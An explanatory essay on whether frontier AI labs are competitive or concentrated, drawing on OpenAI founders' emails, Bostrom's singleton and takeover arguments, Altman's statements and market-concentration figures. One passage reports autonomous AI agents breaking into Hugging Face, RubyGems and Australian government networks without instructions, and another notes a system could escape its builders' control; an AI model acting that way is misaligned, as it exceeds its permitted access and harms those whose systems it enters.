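# Competition versus concentration among frontier AI labs

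## What does it mean for one AI lab to dominate?

Frontier AI labs are the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are few of them, nearly all American or Chinese, and people inside and outside the industry have argued for more than a decade about how many there should be. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they feared that DeepMind, a London lab Google had bought the year before, would build general AI first and control what followed. OpenAI is now a leading lab itself, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still holds that several competing labs are better for the world than one. Critics reply that a frontier led by two or three companies is already concentrated.

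The labs are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The scarcest input to either is compute, the chips and data centres that labs use to train and run their models. The most important chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of them.

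### The labs and their owners

| Lab | Year of founding | Who owns or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company; Google bought DeepMind in 2014 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company; Microsoft holds a large stake |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes; the shares trade on Nasdaq |
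| xAI | 2023 | SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI in early 2026 |
| Meta's AI group | 2013, as Facebook AI Research; Meta Superintelligence Labs since 2025 | Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund |
| Zhipu AI (also Z.ai) | 2019, out of Tsinghua University | Shareholders; the shares trade in Hong Kong |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Private investors, Alibaba among them |
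| Alibaba's Qwen group | 2023 (first Qwen models) | Alibaba |

Any list of frontier labs involves some judgement about which developers are close enough to the front. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, reproduces a safety scorecard from summer 2025 that covers seven leading developers, of which only DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are Chinese.

Two of the American labs are offshoots of OpenAI. Dario Amodei led research there before he co-founded Anthropic, and Musk was one of OpenAI's founders. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, both senior figures at OpenAI, left later to start smaller labs. In the autumn of 2026, a podcast host asked Altman why all four had gone their own ways. According to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), he answered that the stakes are so high that people come to trust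 only themselves to build the technology. Roughly, he said each believes that the other person's approach is bad and that the other person therefore must not accumulate power. Altman was talking about his competitors, who would presumably explain their decisions differently. Still, his account fits OpenAI's own origin as well as theirs, and it suggests that there are several labs partly because the people who run them do not trust one another with a lead.

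Owning a large stake in one of these companies does not mean controlling it. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its seven co-founders kept a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust kept another that lets it elect four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but neither can outvote the founders.

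Even so, the labs have overlapping owners. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns one frontier lab outright and a large stake in another. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, bought Anthropic shares in a private placement alongside Alphabet and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

A lab would dominate in the fullest sense if nobody else on earth were in a position to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for this condition is a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

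Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that no one could thwart its plans. He also counts a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another, if it spreads until joining is in everyone's interest, so a singleton need not be a company or even an organisation. It may contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. All these singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view but all of them end up worse off.

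Bostrom therefore holds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He thinks one could prevent the outcome that worried OpenAI's founders, in which a state, an elite group or an individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everybody else. A singleton set up beforehand might share the benefits more fairly. His main worry is that everything would depend on the singleton turning out well. When a single state goes bad, other states can overtake it, intervene in it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life can be better, but a bad singleton would face none of these correctives. So the case against a dominant lab is not automatically a case against a singleton, since somebody could want a strong world authority over AI to keep any company from becoming a singleton itself.

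The related idea of a *decisive strategic advantage* comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". If the project used those advantages to dominate the world, the result would be a singleton, but Bostrom treats whether it would do so as a separate question.

Bostrom's historical comparison is the American nuclear monopoly. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and he thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage then, or at least been able to get one. Prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated a nuclear first strike or the threat of one. The United States instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, which would have handed its monopoly to an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan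 because the other members could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union, and an arms race followed.

Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation with such a lead might hold back, including expense, uncertainty about the result, and the fact that people rarely stake everything they have on a chance of doubling it. He adds that conspirators could turn on each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on, which gives every member some reason to keep to the old rules. He argues that these restraints would weaken with superintelligence, because an AI system that acts as a single agent has no factions, and a large enough technical lead would make a takeover inexpensive and perhaps bloodless. He concludes that a power with superintelligence and a sufficiently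 large lead would be more likely to use it than past powers were. He gives no probability for this, and he relies on one precedent that he calls only vaguely analogous.

A lab that dominates may not control the AI it builds. Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a system from the people who control whether and how they build it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but its scientists and engineers answered to the US military, which answered to the government and ultimately to the voters. He expects governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seems close to superintelligence. Control of a leading lab's AI might end up with its founders, its shareholders or a state, or the system might escape the control of all of them.

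### Four things people call dominance

Most discussions of dominance concern something well short of world domination, and they conflate four things, any of which a lab can have without the others. A lab may have the best model. It may have the largest market share, in users or revenue. It may control compute, so that others cannot compete without its consent. Or it may hold power over people who are not its customers and so cannot opt out by cancelling a subscription.

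Having the best model does not guarantee a lab the largest market share. In 2022 Google had trained PaLM, a language model that beat its predecessors on most published tests, but kept it in-house. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the chatbot market. A large user base is also an asset in itself. When a podcast host asked Altman what advantage OpenAI had over four or five other companies with capital and talent, he first mentioned that it has more users, according to Infobae.

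A lab can have the best model or the largest audience and still depend on its suppliers for compute. Anthropic's models compete for first place, but it relies on other companies for much of its hardware. By the autumn of 2026, according to The Tech Portal, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease contracts worth some $895.4 billion, almost entirely to obtain computing capacity. Its revenue in the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion. OpenAI had the largest audience, but Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider for about two years after the release of ChatGPT.

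A technical lead over other labs does not amount to power over outsiders. In the spring of 2023, when OpenAI had the best publicly available model, GPT-4, Italy's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data. The company's lead gave it no means of overruling the regulator. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month and made changes before the service returned.

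AI can also affect outsiders in ways that don't depend on a lab's market share. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), autonomous AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the code repository RubyGems, and government networks in Australia during 2026, all without explicit instructions. Sales figures would not reflect these break-ins, and a lab with very few paying users could run equally capable agents. Because nobody ordered the break-ins, they are evidence of what agents can reach more than of anyone's power. A lab would have that power if it could deliberately direct agents to do the same.

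A lab also does not need to control compute to affect outsiders. American export controls restrict DeepSeek's access to the most advanced chips, but in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, with open weights, so anyone may download the trained parameters and run them. Nobody, including DeepSeek, can recall those copies. A company with no control over the chip supply therefore made a decision for everyone, including people who would have preferred that it did not.

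The four are easy to confuse because one can lead to another. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October 2026 Altman described to his employees three ways the race might end. He called one of them terrible. In it, as Infobae summarised the report, a single developer is first to build a system that can improve itself, the system gives the company a growing economic lead, and the company then cuts its rivals off from GPUs, which Altman likened to melting everyone else's chips. In this scenario the best model brings in money, the money buys compute, and control of compute gives the company power over other firms. This is roughly a commercial route to a decisive strategic advantage. Altman said he had included the scenario for the integrity of the analysis and was not proposing it.

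### Two claims

Economists and political theorists would classify these worries differently. *Market concentration* is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, and regulators commonly measure it from market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. *Power concentration* is the degree to which a few people can impose decisions on everyone else, by economic, political or military means. Either can exist without the other. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large airliners but can't impose decisions on the public at large, while a dictator can rule a country whose markets are competitive. Grey and Segerie say power concentration occurs when fewer actors come to control AI capabilities, and they stress that it doesn't require any AI system to behave badly. Their description assumes that control of AI brings power. That may well prove right, but the airliner example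 is a reason to argue for it rather than assume it.

OpenAI's own case for having several labs combines arguments about markets with arguments about power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They write that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power", and that many companies should be able to succeed, not just one. They list all three benefits under a commercial heading. Ordinary economics links competition to progress and choice, but they do not explain how competition would help prevent a concentration of power. Altman had been a little more explicit on the podcast, where he named two extremes in which everything goes badly: people lose control of far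 more capable systems, or one person, company or country holds too much power over the rest. He thought it much better for the world to have several AI efforts competing with somewhat different approaches. The claim to test is therefore that having several labs at the frontier protects everyone else against domination by any one of them.

The opposing claim is that AI is still too concentrated when only a few labs compete. Infobae's *Sam Altman rechaza el monopolio en la IA* (2026) reported Altman's rejection of a single winner, but also noted that a small group of technology companies and private labs holds the computing infrastructure, the access to specialised chips and the data needed to train large models. Meta and Nvidia make a narrower complaint about a standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning, which they say would shield the three largest labs from smaller competitors.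 All five companies have money at stake in that dispute. Altman seems to accept part of the critics' premise, since TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported in August 2026 that he was worried about a few powerful players controlling AI. If the critics are right, rivalry could keep any one lab from dominating the others and still leave everyone outside the group with very little say.

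## Why did OpenAI's founders fear a single dominant lab?

OpenAI's founders explained their fear of a dominant lab mostly in private emails to one another, which became public because the founders fell out. Musk left in February 2018 and sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the non-profit purpose for which he had given money. His lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, revealed many of the emails, and OpenAI released others in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges both sets by date. OpenAI's post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), published during the case, contains the fullest exchange about who should control the company.

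Each side had reasons to release the emails that helped its case. Musk wanted to show that the others had promised him a charity, and OpenAI wanted to show that he had sought a for-profit company with himself in charge. Parts of the emails are also redacted. An email about how rich or famous AI might make the founders could easily have stayed private, so the absence of such motives from the released material is weak evidence. The founders wrote that material at least five years before the lawsuit, so they probably didn't have a jury in mind. But some of them were writing for a donor or for the press, which may have made them sound more high-minded.

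The case went to trial in 2026, and in May a jury rejected Musk's legal claims against OpenAI and its leaders, according to NDTV. No jury could have settled whether the founders had been right about Google, or whether the world is safer with several labs than with one.

### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator and thought he could recruit many of the fifty or so best people in the field. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers could earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk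 replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

Altman did not explain why he singled out Google, and Musk evidently did not need an explanation. Google already employed many of the leading researchers on neural networks. Musk had invested early in DeepMind, and said in 2014 that he did so to keep an eye on the technology. In a 2023 television interview, he traced OpenAI's origin to late-night arguments with Google co-founder Larry Page. He said Page wanted to build a kind of digital god as soon as possible and did not take safety seriously. This is only Musk's account of the private arguments, and he gave it after starting a competing company.

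Altman sent Musk a more detailed plan on 24 June. He wanted the lab to build "the first general AI" and to give individuals more power with it, because a future in which that power was distributed seemed safest to him. He proposed a board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to all of it. The plan would have concentrated considerable power in the five board members, but neither man remarked on this.

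Three days before OpenAI's announcement on 11 December 2015, Musk and Altman traded drafts of its opening paragraphs. Musk wanted to spread AI as widely as possible so that the power of digital intelligence "is not overly concentrated", and Altman wrote that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". In the published announcement, which did not mention Google, the founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". They added that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

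The announcement was also meant to recruit researchers. Musk told Altman that the whole point of it was to attract top talent, and he had earlier insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join, and he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The warning about concentrated power gave researchers a reason to choose OpenAI over other employers. The founders may well have believed the warning too, because they said much the same to one another in private.

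Musk used stronger language in private than anything in the announcement. On 19 February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind within two to three years was probably above 10%, though it might not be above 50%. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Three days later, in an exchange about salaries, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that its victory would be really bad news given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence that DeepMind held this philosophy. In April, when a columnist at *The New York Times* asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg's remarks about AI fears, he wrote that it was wise to ensure that AI's power was widely distributed and that no one company or person controlled it, adding, "That is why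 we created OpenAI."

### The argument in steps

The founders never set their reasoning out in one place. Assembled from the emails and the announcement, it has five premises.

| Premise | Where the founders state or assume it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can stop people from building general AI | Altman, 25 May 2015 |
| Google, through DeepMind, is likely to build it first unless someone overtakes it | Altman, 25 May 2015; Musk, 19 February 2016 and 31 January 2018 |
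| Whoever builds it first could rule over everyone else | Musk, 22 February 2016; Sutskever and Greg Brockman, 20 September 2017 |
| It is safer to spread such power than to leave it with one company or person | Altman, 24 June 2015; the announcement, 11 December 2015; Musk, 27 April 2016 |
| A non-profit working for everyone's benefit would use a lead better than Google would | Altman, 25 May and 24 June 2015; the announcement |

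The conclusion is that the founders should start such a non-profit and try to build general AI before Google does.

The founders gave no argument for the premise about ruling over everyone else, which is the one that most needs an argument. They may have thought that somebody else had already made the case. Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. But Bostrom argued that the danger depended on how large a lead the first project had and how fast its system improved, and the founders paid little attention to either in their emails from this period. If several labs reach general AI within months of one another and none gains a large lead, it matters much less which was first.

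The conclusion supports having a better winner rather than many labs, and OpenAI's founders expected to be that winner. Brockman gave a different argument in March 2016, when a fact-checker at *Wired* asked whether OpenAI thought putting advanced AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection. He answered that using AI to extend individual human wills was the most promising path, because many agents of roughly equal capability could "keep any one bad actor in check". He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

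The better-winner argument makes safety depend on the right lab winning, which implies that this lab should get as far ahead as it can, while Brockman's balance argument implies that no lab should get far ahead, including OpenAI. The difference hardly mattered in 2015, because OpenAI was far behind Google and would improve the balance just by catching up.

By July 2017, OpenAI's leaders planned to do more than catch up with Google. That month Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a memo on what the company needed to build safe AGI. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had 600. The memo, which OpenAI published in 2024, lists "an overwhelming hardware advantage" among those needs. Sutskever hoped to gain that advantage with chips from the start-up Cerebras, and he noted that exclusive access to its design would put OpenAI far ahead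 of the competition. With enough funding, he wrote, they had a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". A lab that only wanted to stop Google from dominating would not have needed to be far ahead of everyone. Fear and ambition are hard to separate in these emails, since both were reasons to hire the same people and buy the same chips.

### The objection to openness

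The founders at first planned to spread power by giving their research away. On 2 January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's launch, someone emailed Musk to object to the interviews he and Altman had been giving about open-source AI. The sender wrote that openness was "not some sort of panacea" and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was very dangerous and might increase the risk to the world. Readers usually take the sender to be Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, but the name is blacked out in *OpenAI Email Archives*.

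The sender linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander had published two weeks earlier. Alexander imagined a careful developer and a careless one racing to build superintelligence. The careless one has an advantage because it doesn't spend years making its system safe. The careful one can win only with a head start, for example because the best researchers have joined it, and it loses that head start if it publishes everything. Alexander thought the danger was greatest in a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. In that case, sharing would not produce a balance of power, because whoever used the shared research first could get too far ahead for anyone else to catch up.

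If Hassabis was the sender, he had a commercial interest, since OpenAI had just spent a month competing with him for staff, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Some critics go further and argue that founding OpenAI spoiled a lead that DeepMind might have used to proceed carefully.

Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Sutskever replied within the hour. He fairly summarised Alexander's worry that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open research helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware, and he did not dispute it. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was still the right strategy in the short term and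 possibly the medium term, because it helped recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" in agreement.

OpenAI did become less open. It delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 language model in 2019, and in 2023 it withheld the details of how it had built GPT-4. Sutskever told *The Verge* in 2023 that the company had been wrong to share its work so freely, although he had proposed sharing less in 2016. Brockman's comments to *Wired* were closer to the 2016 plan. He said that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be best later. He wrote that OpenAI would give away the benefits either way, and that it wanted them to go to the world rather than to any one institution.

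Sharing AI's benefits is very different from sharing its capabilities. A lab that keeps its models to itself and distributes the proceeds can later stop distributing them, and the recipients can't use the proceeds to hold the lab in check. When the founders accepted Alexander's point, they gave up the mechanism behind Brockman's balance argument, at least for the period when AI would be most powerful. From then on, the case for OpenAI depended much more on who would control it.

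### Musk and the "AGI dictatorship"

That question came up in the summer of 2017, when the founders concluded that a non-profit could not raise the billions of dollars AGI would take. They agreed to create a for-profit company and spent about six weeks negotiating over it. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded fairly fixed on owning 50% to 60% of the shares. Musk also wanted to be chief executive.

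Musk described his proposed board in an email of 13 September. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would change quickly as new investors brought in new directors. The board might grow to sixteen seats "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world", and he would then have a quarter of the influence, the least he was comfortable with. He thought he should probably lose if all the other directors truly opposed him. In its summary, OpenAI quotes the words about initial control but omits the rest of the sentence, though the whole email appears underneath. Two days after the email, Musk's wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies as a vehicle for the plan.

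Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about the implications of control for the world, because taking their own success seriously had seemed hubristic. They told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but his conduct in the negotiation suggested otherwise. For instance, he had said he had to be chief executive so that everybody would know who was in charge, though he also said he hated being one.

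They then applied Musk's own argument about DeepMind to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when other structures would avoid the possibility.

Their objection concerns the power that running a dominant lab gives a person, even if that person is good, so it applies not only to Musk and Hassabis but to the head of any lab that gets far enough ahead. Having several labs doesn't remove this danger by itself, because one of them could pull away from the others. A great deal would then depend on whether anybody inside that lab could overrule the person at the top, as it would if there were only one lab.

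Musk had told the two that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was really on track to AGI. OpenAI's later history partly supports both views. In November 2023 the board, which then included Sutskever, dismissed Altman. As Raj Shamani recalled in his interview with Altman, reported by Infobae, some 700 employees threatened to resign, and Altman was back within five days. Musk was right that a threat to leave can be very powerful when enough people join it. But the employees used that power to reverse a decision by the board, which was supposed to be able to remove the chief executive, so the episode is poor evidence that a board can restrain the head of a leading lab.

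Sutskever and Brockman also criticised Altman in the 2017 email. They praised him for counterbalancing Musk and for standing his ground on long-term control when they were ready to ignore the question. But they wrote that they had been unable to fully trust his judgement, that his reasons for wanting the title of chief executive kept changing, and that they wondered whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. OpenAI published these passages in full but built its narrative around the criticism of Musk. The email as a whole is at least as much an argument against giving control to any single founder as against giving it to Musk.

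Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that discussions were over. The following January he told the others that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". The two ways forward he saw were a major expansion of OpenAI or of the AI work at Tesla, his own company. According to OpenAI, he proposed folding it into Tesla, which would have put it under his control.

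### Two promises in the 2018 Charter

OpenAI published a Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left. In it, the company promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It was also concerned that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

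Brockman had anticipated the promise to assist when he answered Musk that January. He wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". In his first email, Altman had wanted to prevent Google from reaching advanced AI first. By 2018 the company accepted in principle that another project might get there first and that OpenAI ought to help it. The founders had come to see two dangers, that the winner would dominate and that racing labs would be careless, and reducing one can increase the other.

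The two promises are consistent on paper. The promise about power covers the uses of AI that OpenAI will enable, not how many labs there should be. The promise to assist covers only a value-aligned, safety-conscious project, and one could reasonably say that a project planning to seize power isn't value-aligned. So OpenAI could keep both promises by helping a leading project that meant to share what it built.

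If the second-placed lab gives its researchers and computers to the leader, the leader's margin over everyone else grows and it loses the rival most able to check it. This fits the better-winner argument but conflicts with the balance argument. The result depends on whether the leader is what it claims to be, which the Charter has no test for. Its suggested trigger for helping another project is based on how likely that project is to succeed and how soon. By the reasoning of the 2017 email, OpenAI should also ask whether anyone inside the project can overrule its chief, since Musk's good intentions were not enough to reassure Sutskever and Brockman.

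OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, which would be hard after years of competing with it. The founders had distrusted Google since before OpenAI existed. The closest real case came in November 2023, when the board approached Anthropic about a merger after dismissing Altman. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined. The Charter's trigger played no evident part, and it was meant for a rival that was ahead of OpenAI, whereas Anthropic was a smaller competitor with a less well-known model.

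### Why other founders started rival labs

People who left OpenAI have since given their own reasons for building something separate. They differ more than one might expect.

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues, and they founded Anthropic. He told *Fortune* in 2023 that the group shared two beliefs: that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them bigger was not enough without work on their safety and values. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that arguing with somebody else's vision is very unproductive, and that it is better to carry out your own with people you trust. He expects others to copy the new company if it does things well, which he calls a race to the top. His stated motive was therefore a disagreement about how to build AI and with whom, not fear that one lab would dominate. He does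 seem uneasy about companies holding this kind of power. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reported that he told CBS it had always been very strange for a private company to build this technology, and that he would accept some form of joint governance by democratic governments.

Musk came closest to repeating the argument of 2015. In April 2023 he said on American television that he would create a "third option" alongside Google and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership. He accused OpenAI of training its models to be politically correct, and proposed an AI that would seek the truth above all and leave humanity alone because people are an interesting part of the universe. A month earlier he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. By OpenAI's timeline, he started xAI that same month. This makes his call for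 rivals to stop less persuasive, though people can fear a race and still enter it, as he and Altman had done in 2015.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence in June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. The founders wrote that their business model would insulate safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure, but they did not mention other labs becoming too powerful. When Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, she made a related complaint, that knowledge of how to train frontier systems had become concentrated in the top research labs.

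These statements were meant for recruits and investors, as OpenAI's own announcement was, and they may leave out motives that would sound bitter or grandiose. Sutskever was writing privately about AGI dictatorship in 2017, and the subject probably still interested him in 2024. By the founders' own accounts, though, only Musk founded a lab chiefly to stop others from controlling AI between them, while Amodei and Sutskever founded theirs because they thought they could build it more safely.

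Altman's explanation on Shamani's podcast, that founders come to trust only themselves, fits some founders better than others. He named nobody, though Clubic's *« Il ne veut pas me laisser trop de pouvoir »* interpreted his answer as including Musk. The link he drew between disliking a rival's approach and fearing that rival's power is plausible, since someone who thinks a rival's safety methods are poor has good reason to fear that rival's lead, even if they never mention power. But his explanation also makes an opponent's objections sound like a matter of temperament. Sutskever and Brockman had given Altman specific reasons for their distrust in 2017, and starting a new lab is one way to act on such reasons.

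### Altman's pluralism

On the same podcast, Shamani asked Altman why starting his own lab reduced the risk from extremely powerful AI. "I believe in pluralism," Altman answered, as quoted by NDTV. He said he didn't think it would be good for only OpenAI to have such AI either, and he called dominance by any one party "very unstable".

In June 2015, Altman wanted to create the first general AI and share it out, with five people settling the hard cases. By 2026 he had adopted the argument Brockman gave to *Wired*, that safety comes from having several developers of comparable strength. He may have honestly changed his mind, but one would also expect a leading company to say this when the public distrusts it and a competitor founded by its former staff is close behind. He did not explain why several labs would be more stable than one, and his claim that dominance is unstable is not obviously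 true, since Bostrom worries about a bad singleton precisely because it might last.

In the same interview, Altman claimed that OpenAI had the best brand and the best technology from chips to models, then said that he wanted everybody else to succeed. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* described a tension between his dislike of concentrated power and his claims about OpenAI's lead. This need not be hypocrisy, because competition depends on companies trying to beat each other, and a sincere pluralist can still run a company that tries to win. It is harder to say what he would do if OpenAI won.

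In September 2026, Altman wrote in posts on X that the results could be extremely dystopian if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI "to impress their worldview onto everyone else". The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quoted him on the "narrow middle path" between that outcome and losing control of the future to AI. He gave a country and a lab as examples of who might end up with too much power. OpenAI's founders had named Google in their emails, but Altman didn't name the lab, so his warning also covers OpenAI, at least in principle.

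Altman has also become more critical of racing. In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, he told a New York conference that he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. "The race dynamic in the fog of war, I think, is a bad thing," he said, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Such a race arises when several labs compete without being able to see what the others are doing. He called for shared safety standards and more openness between competitors.

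Altman's talk to his staff in October also supports this. Besides the scenario in which one company cuts off everyone else's chips, he described two others, according to secondhand accounts of a report in The Information. In one, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect the leading labs. In the other, which he called the "Demis" plan after Hassabis, the labs would pool their research in a consortium like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply models to the participating countries. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência* reported that he seemed to favour the inspectorate, which would leave the labs separate. The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reported that he also told the staff OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

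## How concentrated is the frontier today?

Altman's pluralism needs several labs of roughly comparable strength. Whether the frontier has them in December 2026 depends on the measure. Anthropic reports more revenue than OpenAI, while OpenAI has the largest known audience. Three or four American labs score close together on capability tests, and all of them rely on a handful of companies for chips.

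### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A single firm with the whole market gives 100², or 10,000, and five equal firms give 5 × 20² = 2,000. Shares of 40, 35, 15 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 1,225 + 225 + 100 = 3,150. Squaring makes the firm with 40% add sixteen times as much as the firm with 10%, so leaving out a few tiny competitors changes the result very little. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which for 3,150 is a little over three.

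Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market is highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. A market split equally among five labs would exceed that threshold, with an index of 2,000, and adding a sixth equal lab would lower the index to 1,667. The FTC's chair told staff in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in force under the new administration. From 2010 to 2023 the threshold was 2,500, so a market of five equal labs would have been below it. The agencies use the threshold to pick out mergers for closer scrutiny, so a lab that pushes the index above it by selling a better product does not break any rule.

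### Revenue

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) produced the most reliable revenue figures so far for an independent lab. An American company must file a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, and is legally liable for false statements in the document. Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, and added third-quarter results about a week later. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reported revenue of $4.59 billion for all of 2025, and its *Anthropic revised S-1* reported $16.96 billion for the three months to September 2026 alone. The quarterly figure is unaudited, as interim figures in a prospectus normally are.

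OpenAI is still private and publishes no accounts. In *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, Berber Jin reported revenue of about $10 billion for the same quarter, based on investor documents that *The Wall Street Journal* had viewed. That figure is also unaudited, and the public cannot check it.

If the market consists of only Anthropic and OpenAI, their shares are 62.9% and 37.1%, and the index is 3,957 + 1,376 = 5,333. The index for two firms is always at least 5,000, so most of this result comes from counting only two.

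Google is the most important omission. Igor Pejic (2026) points out in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, a commentary for *Fortune*, that Google bundles much of its business AI into its Workspace and Cloud subscriptions, which makes the revenue hard to separate. If Google earned as much from AI models as OpenAI did, the index would be 3,570, and no figure for Google would bring a three-firm index below about 3,480. If the missing revenue belonged instead to many very small developers, it would have to total about $19.5 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic earns, to bring the index down to 1,800. The market for frontier models is therefore highly concentrated on most plausible guesses about the unpublished revenue.

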